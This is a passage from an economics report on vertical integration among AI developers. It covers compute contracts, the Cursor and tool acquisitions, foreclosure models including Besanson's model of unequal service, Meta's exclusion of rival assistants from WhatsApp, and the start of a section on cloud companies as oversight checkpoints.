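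Two other assumptions in the economic model may not hold for Cursor. The first is that competing AI models are equally capable, but programmers often choose a model because it is better. The second is that a deployer's experience makes adaptation cheaper without improving the underlying AI model, but SpaceX said it wanted Cursor's data partly to improve Grok. If the data makes Grok much better, integration could bring larger gains than the economic model implies, but they would go to SpaceX first.

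### Default placement

A developer with a good application still has to get people to open it. The best evidence of what distribution is worth comes from web search. Google paid other companies $26.3 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers, according to evidence at its antitrust trial. In August 2024 the judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through these contracts.

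Mehta's September 2025 remedies ruling also covered AI, because the government feared that Google would secure distribution for its Gemini assistant as it had for Search. Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts to distribute Search, its Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It also can't require phone makers to install one of these products to get a licence for the Play Store, Android's app store, or to receive payments for another. It can still pay for placement, including default placement, and it kept Chrome and Android. In December 2025 Mehta limited default deals to one year, and in early 2026 both sides appealed.

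A phone maker can therefore take Google's money for Gemini and install ChatGPT beside it. Competitors can bid every year to be the default, but they have to bid against Google. The order binds only Google and concerns its contracts with other companies. It is not a general non-discrimination rule, so Google can keep building Gemini into its own search engine, browser and office software. TechTalks argues that the billions of interactions in those products also help Google train better models, and calls the advantage unbeatable, but offers no measurements.

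Microsoft has a similar advantage in offices through Windows and Microsoft 365, which includes Word and Excel. It can also change the model behind its assistant without customers having to change anything. In September 2025 it began offering Claude alongside OpenAI's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft is in a stronger position than the model developers here because it has the customers and can replace a developer's model.

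Apple has used its position in the same way. It added ChatGPT to its voice assistant Siri in December 2024, and in January 2026 it announced with Google that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini. OpenAI had no control over which other models Apple put on the iPhone alongside ChatGPT.

Developers without such products have started to build them. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in shares. That October it released a web browser, Atlas, and began letting other companies run their applications inside ChatGPT, making it something like an app store. OpenAI wants a route to its users that no phone maker or browser company can sell to someone else, much as Cursor built its Composer models to have a model that no supplier could take away.

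## Which other motives explain the integration, and which fits best?

OpenAI's browser and Cursor's Composer models would protect the two companies if a platform or supplier turned against them. But a company might want such products for reasons that have little to do with hold-up, and most of those reasons lead to different predictions about what it will own and for how long.

Hold-up theory predicts ownership only for highly specific assets. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025) reached the same result in a formal model, where a buyer that needs a costly but less specific asset offers an independent supplier a master supply agreement, which sets general terms and leaves individual orders for later. By that standard, Anthropic's long contracts for general-purpose compute support the theory. Scarcity matters much less than specificity, because a highly specialised asset exposes its user to hold-up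 even when there is plenty of spare capacity.

### Scarce supply

Even a buyer that could use any supplier may find them all sold out. *Vertical Integration in Competitive Markets under Uncertainty* (Carlton 1979) considers markets where prices don't adjust fast enough to prevent this. A firm in such a market gains by making enough of an input for the customers it is almost sure to have and buying the rest. Its own plant stays busy, while outside suppliers are left with the unpredictable part of demand and have to charge more.

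Anthropic has split its demand for compute in much the same way. It uses long contracts instead of ownership for the growth it is fairly sure of, and more expensive short-term compute for surges.

The economist Kenneth Arrow emphasised information instead. A firm that doesn't know how much of an input will be available has a reason to own a producer, so that it finds out sooner. Arrow concluded that this incentive pushes even a competitive industry towards imperfect competition. A shortage can also get worse when a developer reserves capacity for years, because this leaves less for the others and gives them more reason to do the same.

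*The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (Stigler, 1951) describes an extreme case. During and just after the Second World War, price controls in the United States kept the prices of many goods below what buyers would have paid. Buyers couldn't offer more, but they could merge with a seller, so radio manufacturers moved into making cabinets and steel firms into finished products. Such mergers lose their purpose when the controls end, and a developer that integrates because of a chip shortage should likewise lose interest in integrating once chips are plentiful.

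### Suppliers' margins

Integration can also remove a profit margin. Suppose a developer spends 2 to answer a batch of requests, and an application maker can sell 10 − p batches at a price of p. If one company did both jobs, it would charge 6, sell 4 batches and make 16. Two separate companies would each add a margin. The developer would do best by charging the application maker 6, and the application maker would then charge users 8 and sell only 2 batches. The developer would make 8 and the application maker 4, so a merger would raise their joint profit from 12 to 16 and lower the price from 8 to 6.

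Xu and colleagues rely on a similar effect when their merged company drops its internal fee. But the two companies could get the same result without merging if the developer charged 2 per batch plus a fixed fee of between 8 and 12. This motive doesn't depend on specific investments. It therefore predicts mergers mainly where suppliers charge by use and a fixed fee is impractical, with lower prices for users afterwards.

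Cursor is a poor example because it was selling at a loss, so it had no margin of its own to remove. The motive makes more sense for chips. Nvidia dominates accelerators, so it can presumably charge well above its costs, and a developer that designs its own chip keeps some of that markup. Stigler noticed that almost every raw-material cartel had trouble with customers who wanted to supply themselves. After a German coal cartel raised its prices, steel companies, a shipping line and the cities of Cologne and Frankfurt acquired mines. Cologne did so to escape the cartel's price, since it hardly needed coal from one particular pit.

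### Young markets and unfinished products

Stigler argued mainly that vertical integration depends on an industry's age. A young industry needs materials and equipment that nobody sells yet, so its firms make their own. As the industry grows, each task becomes large enough to support a specialist, and the firms hand the work over. Early cotton mills, for example, built their own machinery, and machine-making later became a separate industry. Stigler also compared surveys of American manufacturers with more than one plant. In 1919, 13.0 per cent had plants that made successive products, and in 1937, 10.0 per cent did. The decline is small and the two surveys differed in coverage, so this is weak support for his argument.

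In a related argument, Langlois (2003) claimed in *The vanishing hand* that the large managerial corporations of the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries coordinated production that the markets of their day couldn't handle, and that specialists took over again as markets improved. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares AI today with chipmaking before specialists such as TSMC took over manufacturing. But a trained model is easier to copy than a factory, so AI companies lack the physical protection that chipmakers had.

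Whether AI will follow this path depends partly on how easily specialists can enter. *Market size and vertical integration* (Elberfeld, 2002) confirmed Stigler's prediction for industries where entry is free and firms compete. Those conditions describe model development better than accelerators. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024.

The management scholar Clayton Christensen explained integration by the quality of the product. While a product isn't good enough for its customers, its maker has to design the parts together, because no standard describes how they should fit. Once it is good enough, customers care more about choice, and specialists who make separate parts win them over. The Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory* applies this to Apple, predicting that less integrated makers of phones and wearable devices will gradually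 attract Apple's customers. Every's *Disrupting Disruption Pt. 2* raises the objection that many customers may never find a product good enough.

Models may already be good enough for routine coding work, which programmers leave to Cursor's own model. An application can also send its requests to any of several models through an API, so the connection between application and model is fairly standard. A chip and the model that runs on it depend on each other more closely, so Christensen's theory gives a better reason to design chips than to buy applications.

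### Data, secrecy and rivals

The owner of an application can see what people ask for and which answers they accept. The OECD lists such feedback among the features of AI markets that could help a leading model developer stay ahead. *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy's paper, found that the powerful feedback loops that worried regulators in search and social media seem largely absent from AI. Coding could be an exception, since a programmer who accepts or rejects an edit gives a fairly clear signal of its quality. If developers want usage data, we would expect them to buy products with many active users and to care little about who depends on whom.

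Aguirre suggests that companies may also integrate to avoid sharing sensitive information with partners. If this is their motive, we should expect them to start by owning the assets that would reveal most to a competitor, even general-purpose ones.

A company may also buy a supplier to deprive its rivals of an input. Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, set out conditions under which integration leads to this kind of foreclosure, or is even done for that purpose. A buyer with this motive wants inputs that its rivals can't easily replace. The buyer needn't depend on the input, so it may buy a company that posed no threat to it. *Contested Ground* treats it as an open question whether efficiency or control of critical inputs better explains integration in AI.

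### Expensive shares

Some purchases may happen simply because the buyer can afford them. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) found that the median price-to-earnings ratio, a company's market value divided by its annual profit, was higher for AI firms than for other firms in every economy studied, and in the United States and most of the others it rose between 2010–16 and 2017–24. Investors may simply have expected faster growth, but a company whose shares are expensive still gives up a smaller stake in itself when it pays with them, as SpaceX did for Cursor. If this is the motive, purchases should be paid for in shares and cluster in good years for the stock market.

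### Predictions and outcomes

The table sets each motive's prediction against what developers have done so far.

| Motive | Prediction | Compute | Programming tools | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-up | Companies own specific assets and contract for the rest, even in a glut | Fits: they rent general-purpose capacity and have begun to design chips | Weak: licences let users copy most tools | Partly fits: Cursor built its own models |
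| Scarce supply | Companies secure steady demand first and lose interest in a glut | Fits: long contracts, plus short-term capacity for surges | Doesn't fit: downloads never run out | Partly fits: Cursor lacked compute |
| Suppliers' margins | Companies integrate where suppliers charge far above cost | Partly fits: custom chips avoid part of the margin | Doesn't fit: most tools were free | Weak: Cursor was selling at a loss |
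| Young market | Companies make what nobody sells, then hand it to specialists | Partly fits: OpenAI moved from building to renting | Doesn't fit: the tools were already available | Weak: others already sold coding assistants |
| Joint design | Companies own parts they must design together until products are good enough | Fits chip design | Weak: Anthropic and Bun worked together before the sale | Weak: SpaceX and Cursor did too |
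| Shutting out rivals | Companies buy what rivals need, then withdraw it | Weak: cloud companies still sell to competing developers | Mixed: Stainless and Neptune closed to outsiders, Bun and uv stayed open | Mixed: Anthropic cut off Windsurf, but OpenAI renewed its supply to Cursor |
| Secrecy | Companies own the stages that reveal most | Doesn't fit: Anthropic rents from competitors | Partly fits: Neptune tracked training runs | Weak: OpenAI accepted a contract with SpaceX |
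| Usage data | Companies buy products with many active users | Doesn't apply | Weak: most tools run on the user's own computer | Fits: SpaceX wanted Cursor's records |
| Expensive shares | Companies buy while their shares are high | Weak: Anthropic raised billions and still rents | Unclear: buyers disclosed few prices | Fits: SpaceX paid in shares |

Scarce supply fits best overall, because most of the money goes to compute. Anthropic alone has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, while the largest purchase among the tools and applications was SpaceX's $60 billion acquisition of Cursor. Fear of running out of compute also explains Anthropic's minimum payments better than hold-up does.

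The evidence can't yet separate the two motives cleanly, though. A shortage also makes a supplier's threats more effective, so both motives predict long contracts today. Their predictions would differ in a glut. We would learn little from existing contracts, since some run into the 2030s whatever happens. But if developers stopped signing long contracts for ordinary GPUs and kept designing their own chips, that would suggest that shortage had driven the contracts, and that specificity or the chip suppliers' margins had driven the chip design.

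None of these motives explains the tool purchases well. Hiring good engineers is still the most convincing reason for them, and it explains the closing of Stainless and Neptune as well as a wish to shut out rivals does. For applications, usage data and expensive shares could each explain the Cursor deal, but that is only one case.

### Why developers stay partly unintegrated

All these motives push towards ownership, yet most developers still buy or rent a great deal. The simplest reason is that ownership takes so much money. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and expected to spend about twice that in 2026. It argues that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Anthropic's record stock market listing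 raised only about a quarter of the value of the leases that the company had signed by June but that had not yet started.

Głowicka and Málek point out in *Digital Empires Reinforced?* that cloud customers pay only for what they use and avoid large outlays on hardware. Anthropic's minimum payments reduce that advantage, so it avoids the cost of construction by renting but still bears much of the risk.

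An in-house supplier may also do worse work. Its incentives are weaker, as Williamson described, and it usually has only one customer. An independent chip designer can spread the cost of a design over every developer that buys it, which is Stigler's explanation for why firms give up tasks that get cheaper with volume. OpenAI has recovered some of that advantage by arranging for Microsoft to buy part of its chip output.

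Stigler warned economists against thinking that transactions inside a firm are free, and gave the gun trade of Birmingham, England, as an example. Around 1860 about 5,800 people there made guns, most of them in one small district. The typical master gun-maker owned only a warehouse. He bought barrels, locks and triggers from independent makers, then had a long series of specialists assemble and finish them. Even so, Birmingham was the world's leading producer. But American innovations later revolutionised the trade, as Stigler acknowledged, and Birmingham's arrangement seems to have left little room for technical experiment.

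Coase described how companies become harder to manage as they grow. Aguirre thinks this may be why Alphabet and Microsoft took stakes in AI developers but left them considerable independence. Fear of antitrust authorities could have had the same effect.

The third reason is that technology changes fast. The OECD finds that a model usually stays among the best available for its price for only a few months. A company that uses only its own model gives up the chance to switch, which is the loss Xu and colleagues describe. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that when knowledge goes out of date quickly, a company has to keep paying to renew every capability it holds, so having many becomes expensive.

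AI may also make it cheaper to buy parts separately. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies Coase's reasoning to companies that sell complete AI systems to, say, accountants or lawyers. Customers bought the whole bundle because connecting the parts themselves cost too much. An AI agent can now do much of that work, so customers will pay mainly for the parts that are still hard for an agent to assemble. *The Headless Firm* predicts that the change will be uneven, because a company's central records are still difficult to move.

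Customers also want to avoid depending on one provider. *Contested Ground* reports that businesses use several AI providers at once, probably because earlier technologies locked them in. *Artificial Intelligence* found that in July 2026 every provider had less than a fifth of frontier model use. An application that ran only its owner's model would have trouble satisfying these customers, and SpaceX has kept OpenAI's models in its coding tool.

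### No statistical test yet

Nobody appears to have published a statistical test of these explanations on AI firms. Aguirre noted in 2024 that empirical research on vertical relationships in AI was lacking, and the studies since then address other questions. Rishabh and Shreeti identified 1,246 AI producers and found, using regressions, that bigger economies with more venture capital had more of them, which doesn't explain why a firm buys its supplier. *Business Model Archetypes in AI Foundation Models* (2026) compares 49 model vendors, including their integration strategies, but examines which combinations of strategy, market position and openness go with commercial success. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* reviews the data on firms and AI, including whether firms build capabilities themselves or outsource them, and warns that different measures can lead to different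 conclusions.

A proper test would compare individual inputs, such as one developer's inference chips in one year, and record whether the developer bought them on the spot market, signed a long contract, took a stake in the supplier or owned it. It would then need a separate measure for each motive:

- for hold-up, the cost of moving the developer's software to another supplier and the value of the asset to its next-best user
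- for scarcity, waiting times and the price of short-term capacity
- for foreclosure, how many rivals use the input and how easily they could replace it
- for margins, data and share prices, the supplier's costs, the number of active users and the buyer's valuation when it signed

The small number of frontier developers doesn't rule out a test. Monteverde and Teece studied only two car makers, but they could compare many components. A bigger problem is that announcements cover the purchases companies made but not the ones they considered and rejected, so a test based on them would have no proper comparison group. The test would also need an outside event that changed one motive but not the others, as the Clean Air Act amendments did for Kacker's coal contracts. A sudden surplus of GPUs would work, because it would end the shortage without making custom chips any less specific.

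The public dataset built by Cen and colleagues is a useful starting point because it links every relationship to the original document. When they checked 50 entries by hand, 45 were right in every field they looked at, four had sources they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status. But the dataset has no fields for price, contract length or specificity, and it can't include deals that companies kept private. Anthropic's share prospectus gives some of those terms for its largest contracts, so researchers could learn much more if other developers had to publish such terms too.

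## When does integration shut out competitors?

A developer that buys or builds an application starts to compete with some of the companies that pay for its AI model. It could stop selling to them, charge them more or give them slower service. Economists call it foreclosure when an integrated firm denies or worsens its rivals' access to an input or to customers. A developer can foreclose rivals that depend on it, but it doesn't always have a reason to.

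### The single monopoly profit

Starting in the 1950s, economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago argued that a monopolist usually gains nothing by excluding the companies that buy from it. Robert Bork made the argument famous in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978).

Suppose again that the developer spends 2 to answer a batch of requests and that users buy 10 − p batches at a price of p. Many application makers compete for these users and have no costs except what they pay the developer. If the developer charges them 6 per batch, competition keeps the price to users at 6 too, so users buy 4 batches and the developer makes a profit of 16. If it cut off every application except its own, it would still do best by charging 6 and would still make 16. The developer can therefore earn the full monopoly profit without its own application, and adding one doesn't let it earn that profit twice.

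Excluding outsiders may even cost the developer money. If outsiders made better applications, so that users bought 12 − p batches, the developer could raise the access price to 7, sell 5 batches and make a profit of 25. Forcing users onto its own application would return its profit to 16. On this view, a monopolist that enters its customers' business probably expects to do the work better or more cheaply than they do.

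The argument assumes that the developer can set any access price it likes, that all its customers pay the same price, and that nobody threatens its monopoly. AI developers rarely meet these conditions. Competition limits what each developer can charge, large customers negotiate private terms, and applications that work with several AI models make it easier for users to leave any one of them.

### How exclusion can pay

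*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs also rise. Rivals with higher costs charge more, so the company can charge more too. Suppose a new technical standard adds $2 to the cost of each unit its rivals make and $0.50 to the cost of each of its own, and the market price rises by $1.50. If the company still sells 100 units, its profit rises by $100. This strategy is much less risky than predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals go bankrupt, because the company profits at once and its rivals don't have to leave the market.

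*Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (Ordover, Saloner and Salop, 1990) applied this idea to mergers. In AI terms, suppose two developers sell equally good models to two application makers, and competition keeps the access price close to cost. One developer then buys an application maker and stops selling to the other. The independent application maker now has only one possible supplier, which raises the access price. The independent maker has to charge its users more, which lets the merged company raise its own price, even though no developer had a monopoly before the merger.

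Other economists objected that the merged company would be tempted to start selling to its rivals again. Once the remaining supplier had raised its price, the merged company could profit by undercutting it, which would bring the price back down. OpenAI's reversal over Cursor fits this objection only loosely, because OpenAI said it was worried about distillation rather than lost sales.

Hart and Tirole's model works with only one supplier. Suppose the developer sells to two application makers under private contracts and wants users to buy a total of 4 batches at a price of 6 each. It offers each maker 2 batches for 12. Once one maker has signed, the developer and the other maker can do better by agreeing on 3 batches instead of 2. Users now buy 5 batches at a price of 5 each, so the second maker takes in 15 instead of 12, and the extra batch costs the developer only 2. The first maker takes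 in 10 for the batches it bought for 12.

Application makers who foresee this won't pay 12. In equilibrium each buys about 2.7 batches, users pay about 4.7, and the developer makes 14.2 instead of 16. If the developer buys one application maker, any sale to the other takes revenue from its own application, so it stops selling to its competitor. The price returns to 6 and the merged company makes the full 16. The Chicago economists were right that there is only one monopoly profit, but here the developer has to integrate to collect all of it, and users pay more as a result.

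Hart and Tirole also considered the case where a supplier has limited capacity and, after a merger, steers scarce supplies towards the merged company's own business. Anthropic warns that its cloud suppliers might favour their own businesses in the same way.

A monopolist may also exclude a product that could weaken its monopoly later. In the 1990s Microsoft worked to keep Netscape's web browser from spreading, partly because programmers might have written applications for the browser instead of for Windows. A coding tool that lets programmers switch between AI models with one click poses a similar but milder threat to every developer whose model it offers.

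### An economic model of unequal service

Refusing to sell is conspicuous, but customers may not notice slightly worse service. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a supplier that sells access to its AI model and also runs its own application. The supplier decides the quality of service each application gets, including speed, reliability, how much text the AI model can take in at once, and which features are available.

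The table defines each symbol in the economic model and gives its value in a worked example. The two service levels are calculated from the other values, which are invented to show how the formula works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that comes from the AI service, not from the application maker's own effort | 0.6 |
| m | Supplier's profit margin on each customer of its own application | 1.43 |
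| s_U | Share of potential users who choose the supplier's application | 0.3 |
| s | Share who choose each rival application | 0.1 |
| p | Flat fee that each rival pays for access | 0.27 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival buys access | 0.8 |
| η | Percentage rise in that probability when the rival's service improves by 1 per cent | 0.5 |
| γ | How steeply the cost of providing better service rises | 0.184 |
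| q_U | Service level for the supplier's own application, from 0 to 1 | 0.98 |
| q | Service level for each rival, from 0 to 1 | 0.70 |

Users choose the application with the best quality for its price, allowing for personal taste. Under the demand formula that Besanson uses, a company with share s_U maximizes its profit by setting a margin of 1 / (1 − s_U), which is 1.43 here.

When the supplier slightly improves its own service, its application gets better by α times that amount and wins customers in proportion to s_U × (1 − s_U). When it worsens a rival's service by the same amount, some of the rival's customers move to it, in proportion to s_U × s. Each customer it wins is worth m. But worse service also makes the rival less likely to buy access, which costs the supplier p × ρ × η / q in fees. The supplier therefore gives itself better service when

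α · m · s_U · [(1 − s_U) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

In the example, the gain on the left is 0.6 × 1.43 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.206, and the loss on the right is 0.27 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.154. The gap in service is the gain minus the loss, divided by γ, or about 0.28, with the supplier's own application getting 0.98 and each rival getting 0.70.

The gap grows when service matters more to users (a higher α) or when the supplier earns more on each of its own customers (a higher m). It shrinks when the access fee is higher, because the supplier then earns more from each rival. This is a version of the Chicago argument, since a supplier that can take its profit through the fee has less reason to mistreat the companies paying it.

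The gap also shrinks when rivals can leave more easily. With the other values held fixed, it closes when η reaches about 0.67. That threshold is too low, because the supplier would improve rivals' service as η rose, and each further improvement would then protect less fee income. If rivals' service can adjust while market shares stay fixed, the gap is still 0.16 at η = 0.67 and closes only at about 0.93.

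Most of the gap in this example arises because the supplier earns more from its own application than from access fees. Even if it ignored the customers it gains when a rival's service gets worse, it would still give each rival only 0.77. Unequal service alone therefore doesn't prove that a supplier is trying to weaken its rivals.

Besanson extends the analysis to rivals that have already adapted their applications to the supplier. Suppose switching to another AI model would cost a rival 10. The supplier can attract the rival with equal service, then worsen the service until the rival is almost 10 worse off than it would be elsewhere, a form of hold-up that works through quality instead of price. In another extension, an AI assistant chooses which company's tool to use for a task. Besanson predicts that the assistant will favour its owner's tools more when users are less attentive and the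 choice is harder for outsiders to observe.

The economic model has only one supplier, while application makers can buy from several developers. Besanson defends this by arguing that a product built around one AI model's features may depend on it even in a competitive market. The economic model represents competition only through η, which combines rivals that close down, switch supplier or send some of their requests elsewhere. It also assumes a flat fee, whereas most developers charge by use. Under usage pricing, a rival that lost customers to bad service would pay the supplier less, which gives the supplier another reason to serve it well.

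Besanson ranks four companies using illustrative parameters, not estimates from data, and concludes that Google and OpenAI have the most to gain from discriminating. The sizes of the gaps behind that ranking don't follow from the formula. For Google, Besanson gives a gap of 0.27, but the formula allows at most about 0.08 with the margin and number of rivals Besanson lists. The ranking is better read as an informed opinion about which companies to watch.

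### Is there evidence of worse service?

Developers reserve the right to refuse some customers. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. Google and OpenAI have narrower rules against using their services to develop competing AI models. Besides Windsurf, Anthropic has refused competing developers. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI, which had compared Claude with its own models before releasing GPT-5, and in January 2026 it blocked xAI, which was using Claude through Cursor.

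These refusals are public because the customers noticed them. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no systematic public measurements of worse service. The closest thing to an example came shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, when programmers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse. Some suspected that Anthropic had moved compute to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and Besanson notes that a general shortage of capacity or a change in what people used the model for could have looked the same from outside.

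Besanson proposes to test for discrimination by sending identical requests through a developer's own application and its API at the same time of day. Researchers would repeat this for months, in several regions and price tiers, and compare delays, errors and usage limits. But a developer's own application adds instructions, stored results and tools that the API doesn't include. Some of these are ordinary product features, so researchers would have to decide which ones to equalise before they could call a difference unfair.

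### Keeping the strongest models for chosen partners

A developer can also give some customers a better model than others. In April 2026 Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4.7 to all paying customers but gave only about 12 partners access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, through its Project Glasswing programme.

Besanson treats this as a separate mechanism and describes it with two numbers. The tier gap, τ, is the capability difference between the strongest model and the generally available one, divided by the strongest model's capability. If they score 80 and 60 on a test, τ is 0.25. Partner exclusivity, κ, is the fraction of paying customers who can't use the strongest model. For cybersecurity, Besanson puts τ at 0.25 to 0.40 and κ at 0.95, although κ would be almost 1 if only 12 of Anthropic's more than 300,000 business customers had access.

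An excluded application maker can't fix this problem by paying more or writing better software around the weaker model. In the economic model, a τ of 0.3 raises the service level of partners and the developer's own applications from 0.70 to 0.91, while excluded firms stay at 0.70. Besanson argues that the advantage lasts as long as the developer withholds the model. That seems too strong, because other developers may release an equally good model.

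Developers can have a good safety reason to restrict a model. A model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software could help attackers, so it makes sense to let defenders use it first. Suppose an unrestricted release would be expected to cause 100 units of harm, and restricting it prevents 60 of them but causes users 20 units of harm through weaker competition. The restriction is then worthwhile. If it prevented only 10 units, it would do more harm than good, regardless of the developer's stated safety reasons.

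The evidence on Glasswing mostly supports Anthropic's safety explanation. Anthropic published its reasons, included its competitors Google and Microsoft among the partners, and committed to a broader release once it had suitable safeguards. A company that mainly wanted to hold back other AI developers would be very unlikely to give Google the model. But including Google and Microsoft does little to help a small security company that isn't a partner and competes with one, and that company loses customers even if Anthropic's motives are entirely good.

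Other developers also reserve some of their best models or features. Google and OpenAI mostly keep them for customers on more expensive plans, which is less worrying for competition because a rival can buy the same plan.

### WhatsApp and rival assistants

The closest real case of foreclosure concerns access to users rather than to an AI model. Meta owns WhatsApp, which had more than 2 billion users in 2025, and offers its own assistant, Meta AI, inside it. Until January 2026, other companies could also offer assistants there through an interface that Meta provides for businesses. These assistants included ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller ones such as Luzia and Poke, according to Teresa Ribera, the European Union's competition commissioner (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

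In July 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a case about the prominent place Meta gave to Meta AI in WhatsApp. On 15 October, Meta introduced terms that banned rival general-purpose assistants from the interface, with full effect from 15 January 2026. The authority widened its investigation in November and on 24 December ordered Meta to suspend the terms, according to the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025). When it widened the case, it estimated that WhatsApp had more than 37 million users in Italy.

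The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections in February. Meta then let rival assistants back into WhatsApp in Europe from March, but charged them between €0.0490 and €0.1323 per message, depending on the country, according to Dataconomy, a technology news site. At those rates, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost an assistant's maker between €29 and €79 a month. The Commission treated the fee as equivalent to the ban. Meta stopped charging in May. Italy closed its case on 8 June because the Commission had extended its own to cover Italy (Armellini, 2026, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*).

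A day later the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp on the terms that applied before October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) says that Meta appears to have dominated the European market for consumer messaging applications since at least January 2023, and to have abused that position by closing off access it had previously given others. The order is an interim measure, which the Commission can impose before finishing a case if it sees a risk of serious and irreparable harm. It had used this power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or June 2029 at the latest.

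Meta objected that the Commission was letting some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. According to MLex's summary of the decision, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

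Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), updated in October, sets out where rival assistants now stand:

| Place | Access for rival general-purpose assistants |
|---|---|
| European Economic Area, including Italy | Allowed, free since 13 May 2026 |
| Türkiye | Allowed, free since 15 October 2026 |
| Brazil | Allowed since 11 March 2026, for a fee per message |
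| Everywhere else | Not allowed, unless the law requires it |

Meta allows rival assistants only where a government requires it. Its ability to serve them across Europe weakens the technical argument for the ban. Researchers could also measure how much the ban matters by comparing how many people use assistants such as Luzia in countries with and without access.

Besanson's condition helps explain why a ban could be profitable. Before October 2025 the assistants paid nothing for their replies, so p was zero and Meta had no fees to lose by excluding them. Under the Chicago argument, Meta would do better to charge them instead. Meta did try charging, but the Commission thought no competitor could sustain the prices.

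The harm to competition is harder to establish. *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that European law makes it easier to condemn a company for withdrawing access than for never granting it. In the main case, though, the Commission may still have to show that rivals can't do without WhatsApp. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 by Besanson's figures, and most of them presumably reached it through its own website and apps. A small, little-known assistant needs WhatsApp much more. Steptoe also points out that a court suspended a similar Commission order against the data company IMS Health in 2001, and that the Commission later withdrew the order.

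The Commission has since acted on Android, another route to users. In July 2026 it issued binding measures to Google about how rival assistants can compete there, according to *Reaching tipping point* by Hausfeld, a law firm that specialises in competition cases.

### Lower prices, better products and the freedom to switch

An integrated company may also win customers because it serves them better. In the earlier example, the price fell from 8 to 6 when two companies that each added a margin merged. Lafontaine and Slade surveyed research on many industries in 2007 and concluded that companies' decisions to integrate usually benefit consumers too. Few of those industries resemble AI, where one company may hold both the input and the users, but the survey is a good reason not to assume harm whenever a developer buys an application.

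The trouble is that a low price can help users and squeeze rivals at once. Meta also sells an AI agent that answers customers' questions on behalf of shops and other businesses on WhatsApp. Since October 2026 it has charged those businesses a delivery fee for each reply that comes from a person or from another company's AI, while its own agent has a single price that includes delivery. Meta (2026) estimated what 1,000 replies to users in Brazil would cost:

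| Who writes the replies | AI | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's simpler AI | About $20 | About $7 | About $27 |
| Another company's more complex AI | About $90 | About $7 | About $97 |
| Meta's own agent | Included | Included | $40–50 |

Most of the difference between $97 and Meta's price comes from what Meta thinks other AI companies charge, not from its delivery fee. To match the price of Meta's agent, another company would have to supply its AI for about $33 to $43. If Meta's agent costs less than that to run, an equally efficient competitor could match it, and businesses get a cheaper product. If it costs more, Meta is subsidising its agent in a way that competitors who pay for delivery can't copy. Meta doesn't publish the cost, so outsiders can't tell which.

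Joint design is another possible benefit, since a developer that runs its own coding tool quickly learns where its AI model fails. But Bun and Cursor were both working closely with their buyers before the sales closed, so some of this benefit doesn't depend on ownership.

The strongest reply to worries about foreclosure is that customers can switch to another model. Windsurf, for example, could still offer Gemini after it lost most of its access to Claude. Brookings argues that one developer's refusal to supply its model might not shut out a competitor while other developers offer equally good models, and that openly available Chinese models are a cheap alternative if the American developers all refuse. Software such as LiteLLM, which passes requests to whichever model a company prefers, makes switching easier. In Besanson's terms, the alternatives and the easier switching both raise η.

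Being able to switch models protects an independent coding tool less if every large developer has its own coding tool, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all do. Each developer has a reason to be wary of supplying these competitors, and if one stops, the others can charge them more, as in the merger that Ordover, Saloner and Salop described. An openly available model would limit how much they could raise the price. An assistant maker that loses access to WhatsApp has no such substitute, because its users chose WhatsApp to reach their friends and won't move to another messaging service to keep an assistant.

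## What happens to outside oversight when a developer integrates?

A supplier's power to refuse service can protect the public if the supplier won't help a developer do something dangerous, though it can also harm competition, as it does where Meta keeps rival assistants off WhatsApp. Cloud companies, makers of testing software and competitors each see part of what a developer does, so when the developer buys or replaces one of them, fewer outsiders can see its work.

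### Cloud companies as checkpoints

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out this idea in full for compute. Governments learn about frontier models mostly from the companies that build them, and those companies may have growing reasons to obscure the results. When a developer trains a large model on rented compute, the cloud company could give governments a second account of what happened.

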